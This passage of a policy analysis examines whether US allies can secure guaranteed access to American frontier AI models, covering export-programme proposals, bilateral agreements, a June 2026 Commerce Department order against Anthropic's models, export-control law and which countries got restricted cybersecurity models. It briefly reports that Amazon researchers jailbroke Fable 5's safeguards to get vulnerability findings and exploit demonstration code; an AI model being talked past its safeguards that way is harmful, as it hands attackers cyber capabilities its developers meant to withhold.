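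IFP counts the power to withdraw service as an advantage of selling American-run cloud services instead of chips, at least to countries that are not close allies. The operator can check who its customers are and "revoke access if necessary". IFP also recognises that most countries want American technology without becoming dependent on it. It suggests three measures, none of which would keep the service running after a withdrawal: placing data centres inside the buyer's country, using hardware that hides the buyer's data from the operator, and supplying tools with which the buyer can test the models itself.

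GPPi suggests that the programme could make access less secure. Washington might offer restricted technology only to countries that buy the whole American package, or use it as a concession in other negotiations. A buyer that accepted the package would depend more on the United States at every layer and find it harder to change any one supplier. GPPi's less alarming interpretation is that the administration has no settled plan and may end up claiming credit for sales that the companies would have made anyway. The call for proposals is loosely written, which gives some support to that interpretation.

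### The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal

The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (February 2026) proposes narrowing the exports programme's focus to treaty allies and important "swing states" in the Global South, countries that might choose either American or Chinese technology. It argues that the market will undersupply some of these countries because buyers may not know what AI is worth to them, sellers may struggle to coordinate, and companies may prefer the most profitable customers to the most strategically important ones.

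Under the proposal, the government would first organize exporters into consortia and influence what they offer, so that they don't simply sell chips to national projects that are unlikely to succeed. American diplomats would then find customers, respond to worries about sovereignty and seek agreement on technical standards. Public finance would reduce the risk of projects where capital is scarce. Early successes would serve as models for later projects.

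IFP would instead direct the programme's scarce money first to contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and avoid subsidising sales in the European Union and the Gulf, where American companies are already strong. The Foundation's plan is more promising for Germany or Japan, because treaty allies are one of its two priorities. Both countries would probably benefit more from the diplomacy than from the finance, since they can already borrow cheaply.

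An access guarantee would fit best within diplomacy about sovereignty. The Foundation wants American AI to become the default before China offers a credible alternative, and a buyer that fears losing service has a reason to keep that alternative open. An ally could therefore argue that a promise of continued supply would serve the proposal's aim, but coordination, sales diplomacy and finance don't amount to such a promise. Four months after the Foundation wrote, Washington cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models, which made the fear of losing service much easier to justify.

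### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Partner gives | American side gives | Promise about models | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE partnership, 2025 | Matching investment in US data centres; limits on China ties | Campus support; chips | None in the public summaries | Public summaries don't call it binding |
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, 2024 | Security and data safeguards | $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft | None in the embassy's account | The UAE Embassy calls its standards binding |
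| UAE chip rule, 2026 | G42 and Core42 to become American or reapply | Licence-free chips for listed users | None | Binding US regulation, which Commerce can amend |
| Stargate UAE, 2025 | Investment in US Stargate sites | One-gigawatt cluster | ChatGPT nationwide, without model, price or duration | Company announcement |
| Saudi arrangements, 2025 | Investment pledge, first $600 billion | Chip licences; planned xAI data centre | Grok nationwide, without detailed terms | Pledges and announcements |
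| UK technology deal, 2025 | Research and policy cooperation | The same, plus export promotion | None | Non-binding memorandum |
| Stargate UK, 2025 | Sites in Britain | OpenAI to "explore" using 8,000 chips | Models "can run" locally | Company announcement; project paused |
| Japanese and Korean technology deals, 2025 | Research and policy cooperation | The same, plus export promotion | None | Non-binding memoranda |
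| Japanese and Korean investment pledges, 2025 | $550 billion and $350 billion | Lower tariffs; a share of returns | None | Non-binding, with tariffs as a penalty |
| US–India statements, 2025–26 | Planned purchases of US goods | More trade in AI chips | None | Statements of intent |
| American AI Exports Program | Purchase of an American package | Finance, licensing and diplomatic help | Models included; no assurance of continued supply | Government support for sellers |

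## How Washington can override a company's promise

Even if a provider signed the kind of guarantee these agreements lack, the American government could forbid the company to keep it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did this to Anthropic with a letter that took effect the same day. The letter bound only Anthropic, but users in every allied country lost access to the company's two strongest models.

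### The order of June 2026

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved partners for defensive work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

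On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials to tell them its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they didn't describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

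Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to a ministry in London, a Canadian programmer working in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, while its other models kept running.

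More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. President Trump said on 19 June that he didn't see Anthropic as a threat to national security, but the order stayed in force. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the order, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

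Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, and Washington did not treat all of them alike. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change". Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

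### Two accounts of the security flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the government's side the day after the order. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Sacks, the jailbreak unlocked abilities that amounted to a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official told Axios for its first report, *Scoop* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

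Anthropic says the flaw was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could also write the demonstration code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask.

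If those tests are right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model. The government has published no tests that contradict them. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. This evidence makes Anthropic's account of the flaw more convincing, though most of it comes from the company. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic reacted too slowly on the Friday.

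Officials may also have worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, a suspicion reported in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call.

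Anthropic was also in a political dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the order, but an ally that depends on one provider has reason to worry about that provider's relations with Washington.

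Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. An ally that had been promised equal treatment could not complain, because American customers got the same filter.

Hoefer describes two tests that a government could use to decide whether to restrict a model. The first would restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other models don't, so restrictions would be rare. The second would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too, which could cover nearly every frontier model. The first test is harder to apply, because officials must know what every other model can do. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. A guarantee of frontier access would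 cover those same models.

### The export-control machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations. Wilfully breaking these rules is a crime, which helps explain why a company would comply with them before challenging them.

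BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to everyone. It can also privately notify one company, through an is-informed letter, that it now needs a licence. BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, including some of Nvidia's chips in 2025. Those letters concerned particular customers or countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

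The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency reviewed the Anthropic order. The State Department, which manages relations with the allies, therefore had no formal say in cutting them off.

The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled chip designs to a German colleague, she has legally exported them to Germany. The rule doesn't apply to releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

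Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a section of the regulations that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

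The second ground is a poor fit for an order against allies, because the section concerns a short list of countries and the letter covered the whole world. The government could reply that a Chinese agent can more easily reach a model on general sale in Canada, but Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he feared. The first ground has a procedural problem. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

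### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When a hospital in Lyon sends a question to Fable 5, the model stays on a server the provider controls and only an answer crosses the border. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) distinguishes three things the government might claim to be controlling: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because they are a file that somebody could send abroad. But the hospital never receives them, so a control on weights alone would affect only the company's foreign employees who handle the file, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the flaw.

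Some of a model's answers might count as exports too. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyber weapon could meet that definition. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would hardly justify banning summaries of patients' files. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help build.

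For the deemed-export rule to apply to access itself, the provider must have "released" technology to the user. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access isn't enough. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The government could answer that a rival can still copy much of a model's ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule.

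The cloud industry has also long relied on opinions that BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS found in the first that a company renting out computing power isn't the exporter of what a customer creates with it and then sends abroad. In the second, it found that such a company doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who can see its customers' controlled data. These two opinions concern the customer's technology, so they don't quite settle how the rules treat a provider's own model. But Mayer Brown reads all three as a consistent position that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

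The critics have the better legal argument, but it did little to help foreign users in June. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. One of its customers, the American company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June after its teams in Canada lost access. By then the models had been off for eleven days, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

Congress may settle the question in the government's favour. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items it controls. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that BIS didn't yet have this power. If the bill became law, another order like June's would be much harder to challenge, though BIS would not be required to restrict allies.

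BIS could also restrict remote use through its control over chips. Shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export, so BIS could make the licence for a foreign data centre's chips depend on who the centre's customers are. If BIS refused chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, a Polish hospital using an American model would lose nothing, but a host country that hoped to sell its spare capacity to Chinese customers would have to give up that plan. Washington could impose other conditions on foreign data centres in the same way.

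### The 2025 rule on weights and country tiers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a public rule on many of the same questions, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could import advanced chips with few limits. Most other countries, including the UAE, India and NATO member Poland, faced caps on how many chips they could buy. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out.

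The rule also put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control for the first time, with exemptions for the closest allies. It didn't control remote use of a model. A ministry in Warsaw could have kept using an American model over the internet, but a provider that wanted to place its best weights in Poland would have needed a licence or a specially authorised data-centre operator.

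The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the control on weights still exists as a category but that BIS does not enforce it. BIS might therefore be able to revive the control quickly.

Allies benefited from the rule being public. Germany could see its tier before it approved a data centre, and Poland could see that its tier was a problem and lobby to move up. The June 2026 order treated Germany and China alike, and nobody outside the American government and Anthropic could read it until the press obtained a copy. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control that defines which technical features of a model cause concern. A host could then at least see which models were likely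 to need a licence.

### Other ways to interrupt supply

Export control is the only one of these powers that Washington has used to shut off a frontier model, but it has others. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily let the government preview new models for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence. However, S&P Global reported that Kessler had warned Congress that BIS has ways to restrict a model whose developer does not take part. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) also questions how voluntary the review can be after what happened to Anthropic.

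OpenAI has already delayed a release at the government's request. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step and, according to Axios, said such reviews were not sustainable. The government issued no order against OpenAI that a court could examine. An ally that had signed with both companies as a precaution would have found the newest models from both restricted on the same day, although it could still have used their older ones.

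A 30-day review before release delays everyone, so it doesn't break a promise of equal timing. But under the model clause, a provider that admits an American bank to a restricted release must judge a German bank by the same criteria. If officials help choose the trusted partners, the provider may no longer be free to apply the same criteria to both.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 could interrupt supply even if Washington placed no restrictions on foreigners. It lets the president require a company to fill orders for national defence before its other contracts, although Congress has to renew this power from time to time. The Act covers services as well as goods, so the Pentagon could probably use it to order computing. In the earlier example of a shortage, a provider had 500 units of computing capacity left and owed 300 to reserved customers. If the Pentagon ordered 250 units, only 250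 would remain for those customers, even if the provider stopped all training and all other sales. The host would get 25 of its 30 units.

Hosting chips in Poland might help a little, because secret defence work would often have to run in secure American buildings and the Pentagon would have less use for chips there. But the company could move American customers' work to the Polish chips to free up capacity in the United States, unless the contract reserved those chips for Polish users.

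The president can also impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. According to the Harvard Law Review, the act is a weaker basis for an order like June's because it protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Using the act against an ally would also be drastic, since the president would first have to declare a national emergency.

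The regulations let BIS suspend or revoke an export licence even after granting it. An ally that persuaded Washington to license its data centre could therefore lose the licence whenever Washington chose, unless the American government separately promised to keep it in force.

### Whether a data centre in Poland would have changed the outcome

Suppose Anthropic had been running Fable 5 since 9 June in an American-owned data centre near Warsaw, with its capacity reserved for Polish users. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists what the letter covered: exporting the model from the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Together with the phrase "wherever located", this list suggests the following answers for the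 Warsaw case.

| Event at the Warsaw site | Licence needed if remote use is an export | Licence needed if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay on the machines | No | No |
| A Polish doctor asks the model a question | Yes | No |
| Anthropic sends a corrected copy of the model | Yes | Yes |
| The operator copies the model to a backup site in Germany | Yes | Yes |
| A Polish company takes over the model from the American operator | Yes | Yes |

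The doctor is a foreign person wherever the chips are, so both answers for her would be the same if Anthropic served her from chips in Virginia.

Hosting does, however, make the arrangement depend more on the undisputed part of export law. An API customer served from Virginia has a good argument that nothing is exported, because the weights never have to leave the United States. For the Warsaw site, the weights have to cross the border at the start and again whenever Anthropic replaces the model. They also have to be sent to the backup site that the host would want in case of an attack. An is-informed letter limited to weights would block all of these transfers without affecting API users.

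The legal details would hardly have mattered on 12 June. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and switched the models off within hours, even for Americans whom the order didn't cover. It would surely have stopped the Warsaw machines as well. If they needed a new key from the company every day, they could not have run the model by Saturday night. The host could have cut off the building's electricity in protest, but this would have had no effect because the model would already have been off.

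A secured government building with its own copy would have had a better chance of keeping the model running during the 18-day order. If its keys lasted 90 days, there was only a one-in-five chance that they would expire in that time. But a site that receives new models on a physical drive every few weeks would probably not have had Fable 5 three days after its release. It would have been running an older model such as Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. A longer order covering the model it was using would have been more serious, because all the keys would have expired after three months.

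An American company may find it easier to apply the next order to foreigners alone. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can reliably identify foreign users this way, it could cut them off while still serving Americans, and a data centre reserved for Polish users would be especially easy to separate. In June, American businesses lost Fable 5 too, and the four members of Congress who questioned Lutnick were worried about its use inside the United States. An ally that lost access alone might wait longer than 18 days.

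## Which allies got access in 2026

Some allies waited much longer than 18 days for Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity models in 2026. The order in which countries got them is a rough test of whether hosting data centres, investing in the United States or being a close ally brings earlier access. The test is rough because no country had a compute-for-access deal. The agreements signed since 2025 promised almost nothing about models, so signatories could hope for goodwill but had no right to access.

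The test also covers only restricted releases. Allies could usually buy models on general sale at the same time as Americans, whether or not they had invested.

### Project Glasswing's first partners

On 7 April Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, all American. They include the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use of the model.

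Anthropic chose these partners itself, and they offered software that much of the world relies on. Even American agencies had to negotiate for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes the White House discussing terms with the company while agencies asked the president's budget office whether they could use the model.

Among U.S. allies, Britain was the main one with early access to Mythos. Its AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, could examine Mythos while most other users were American, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. RUSI distinguishes access for testers from access for defenders, who use a model to repair their own systems. The institute's access let it measure how dangerous Mythos was, but did not let a British hospital use the model to scan its own network.

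Countries without access to Mythos still benefited from the flaws it found in widely used software. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and users everywhere could install the maintainers' fix. But they could not have the model check software that only their own ministries or banks used.

In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The White House opposed this over concerns about security and compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint," as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

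This is the one episode in which hosting could have mattered directly, because a host helps to supply compute. But the data centre would have had to be running already, so a fast permit for a site opening in two years would not have got anyone into Glasswing in May.

### The June expansion and the G7

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 new organisations to Project Glasswing. Five weeks earlier, the White House had opposed an expansion less than half that size. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had first spent several weeks working with existing partners, the security industry and the American government.

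The announcement gave two criteria. An organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and a successful attack on its code had to be potentially catastrophic. Neither criterion depended on what the organisation's government had built or invested. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New Zealand has about five million inhabitants, so a firm there could reach that number only if people in many other countries depended on its software.

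Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The *Financial Times* got a partial list of countries from a person familiar with the matter, which TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats. The list includes eight European countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), India, South Korea and four other countries in Asia and the Pacific. Switzerland and India have no defence treaty with the United States, so access evidently did not require a formal alliance.

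Anthropic also invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, after meeting the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using Mythos, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains. The negotiations partly concerned how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while European officials used the model.

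Ten days after the expansion, the Commerce Department's order cut off every foreign user of Mythos 5. Some of the new partners may not have passed the security checks by then, so being on the June list doesn't prove that an organisation ever used the model.

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations discussed wider access with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, describes a plan to admit "trusted partners", which a diplomatic source said could be countries or companies. The difference matters for a compute-for-access deal because a government can bargain for its country's status, but if Washington approves companies one by one, it could admit a French bank and refuse a French hospital.

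The G7 governments published no criteria, and RUSI found the outcome inconclusive. After Lutnick lifted the June order, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its international Glasswing partners could return.

### The NATO summit and White House approval

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Two days earlier, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access to frontier AI models would be discussed informally and barely appear on the official agenda. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that NATO had to adapt and that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first. The allies could offer shared defence in return for access. No access rule is publicly known to have come out of the summit.

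By mid-July the White House had taken over much of the decision from the companies. Anthropic now needed government approval for its Glasswing partners, and OpenAI needed it for partners in Daybreak, a similar programme, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The account comes from two people who spoke to CNBC. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. No criteria for these approvals are publicly known, so an ally could not tell whether a data centre would help its case.

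In August Anthropic found a way to reach more defenders without giving them direct access to Claude Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a result, such as a suggested repair, so customers can't ask it to write an attack. A guarantee that covered only direct use of a model would not cover this kind of access.

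### The dispute over the British institute

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in the autumn, only a set of American organisations could use it. It was also the first Anthropic model the British institute did not test before release, according to Kelly's 9 September report, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

The explanation, which emerged two weeks later, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). But the institute had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, so in practice something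 had changed. The official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

In October the White House reversed its request, according to the *Telegraph*, as cited in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it privately (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

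The White House made both decisions and published no criteria for either. Britain could offer skilled testers, whose work helps the companies find weaknesses before release. Butcher mentions no data centre or investment in exchange. Britain's record as a host was getting worse, because Microsoft left Nscale's site that same month. The public evidence is mostly press reports with unnamed sources, though, and the two governments may have made a private agreement.

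### What has happened since

On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with published entry rules. It has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Level | Purpose | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Everyday security work, such as confirming flaws and responding to attacks | None by default | Two days |
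| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

All three levels include Mythos. The published requirements do not restrict applicants by nationality, and a government's own testing team can apply. One accepted proof of competence is CHECK, a British accreditation. An electricity company in Poland could therefore apply just as one in Ohio could, even if its government had offered nothing.

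The American government still helps Anthropic review every application at the top level, and existing Glasswing partners are moving to that level. The rules don't guarantee that foreign applicants will be approved as often as American ones, and Anthropic has published no approval figures by country.

If the published rules work as written, the delay for foreign defenders has shrunk. They waited eight weeks from the first release of Mythos to the June expansion. Mythos 5 returned to American organisations on 26 June, and 11 weeks later, on 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had it. Foreign defenders could apply for Mythos 5.1 after about a month. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists that model, released in November, as available to vetted organisations through the verification programmes, with no separate stage for Americans.

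American agencies have the further advantage that their verified security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 since 30 November in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for American government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

### The Genesis programme

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission concerns government supercomputers, not commercial models. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) reports that all 24 are American.

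The order sets out how American companies can get access through research agreements, which cover matters such as intellectual property. For international partners, it only provides for exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate". Sofi contrasts this with AUKUS, the defence partnership through which Australia, Britain and the United States develop quantum technology and autonomous weapons. Australia is investing $3.4 billion in such technologies, but it had no way to get access to the machines that could train the models those technologies need.

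Sofi wants Congress to require the department to offer AUKUS partners the same kind of research agreement. He admits this would be politically difficult. Australia and the United States don't recognize each other's security clearances, and Australia would want assurance that it would keep control of models trained on its submarine data. Genesis is weaker evidence about frontier models than Glasswing is, since it was designed for American science and industry from the start. But it shows that close military partnership and heavy spending did not bring Australia into the first group.

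### Allies compared

| Ally | What it had offered | Known access to restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Testing institute; data-centre sites, with the largest projects stalled | Tested Mythos in spring; excluded from tests of Mythos 5.1; readmitted in October |
| Japan | $550 billion of investment in the United States | Organisations on the June list |
| South Korea | $350 billion of investment; memory chips | Organisations on the June list |
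| New Zealand | No comparable pledge | Organisations on the June list |
| European Union | Planned purchase of $40 billion of American chips | An OpenAI cybersecurity model by early July; Mythos 5 by September |
| UAE | $1.4 trillion of investment; the Abu Dhabi campus | None reported |

Japan's investment brought it no visible advantage. Its organisations appear on the same list as those of New Zealand, whose economy is smaller than the Japanese pledge. Japan might have received more places or better terms, but nobody has published the number of partners in each country.

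Britain got earlier access, though only for testing. The British institute's expertise, built up since 2023, explains this better than hosting compute does. The institute was testing Mythos in the same spring that OpenAI paused Stargate UK, and the United States had already suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal by then.

The UAE is the hardest case to judge. It had given more than any other country, but it is missing from the list of fourteen. Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, so the UAE could have been one of those not listed. The Gulf technology site tbreak reported that in the autumn, users in the UAE, like those in most of the world, could buy Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1.

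Anthropic was also not a party to the large Emirati or British projects. OpenAI was, so a fairer test is whether it gave the UAE its restricted models sooner than it gave them to countries without a Stargate site. The EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber by 1 July, and ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). No comparable dates are public for the UAE, so there is too little evidence to tell.

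There is no recorded case in which a data centre or an investment pledge demonstrably got an ally earlier access to a restricted model, though one could have helped in private. It is also unknown how a company would have behaved under a contract that promised access, because no ally had one.

### What Washington expects and how allies answer

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the administration judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race. Trump told Axios that Europe was "losing their way entrepreneurially" and called it crazy that Britain was leaving North Sea energy unused. The North Sea remark suggests that an ally with plentiful power might please him, but he didn't offer access to models in return for power.

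Washington also has a security reason for going first. Stanciuc reports that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test, and officials would want to repair these before others had the model. But allies use much of the same software and may have the same flaws, so while they wait for access, they know less about their own exposure.

Allied governments have responded in different ways. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, welcomed closer talks with Anthropic but said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". The EU had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, the week before. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments would work with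 American suppliers where possible and otherwise build without them.

Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, thinks Washington is repeating a mistake it made then. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), he recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that the spying did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. European courts and customers stayed distrustful for years. Kerry expects the June order to have a similar effect, and notes that some 46 countries are already paying for about 135 sovereign AI projects.

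RUSI sees the same pressure in Britain, where a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring real independence.

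## What courts and treaties could enforce

No ally could sue over its place in the 2026 queue, because none had an enforceable promise. With a signed guarantee, an ally could win damages from a provider that broke it for commercial reasons. If the American government ordered the provider to cut off access, the ally would probably recover nothing unless the contract required the provider to pay anyway. A promise from the American government would be even harder to enforce, because American courts rarely review export controls.

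### Suing the company

A host government and an American provider would probably choose arbitration, because neither would trust the other's courts. They would name a neutral city such as Singapore and a governing law, often England's or New York's. More than 170 countries, including the United States, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which commits their courts to enforcing foreign arbitration awards. A host that won in Singapore could therefore collect from the company's assets in California. But American courts can refuse to enforce an award that violates public policy, and they would surely refuse one that required a company to break export law.

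Arbitration often takes more than a year, and by then a newer model would probably have replaced the one in dispute. The contract should therefore let an emergency arbitrator act within days, for example to stop a provider from using the host's reserved chips for training.

The host would also have to prove its loss. A ministry whose staff worked more slowly for a month has no lost sales to show, so the parties would do better to agree in advance on a sum for each day without service. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, because courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment.

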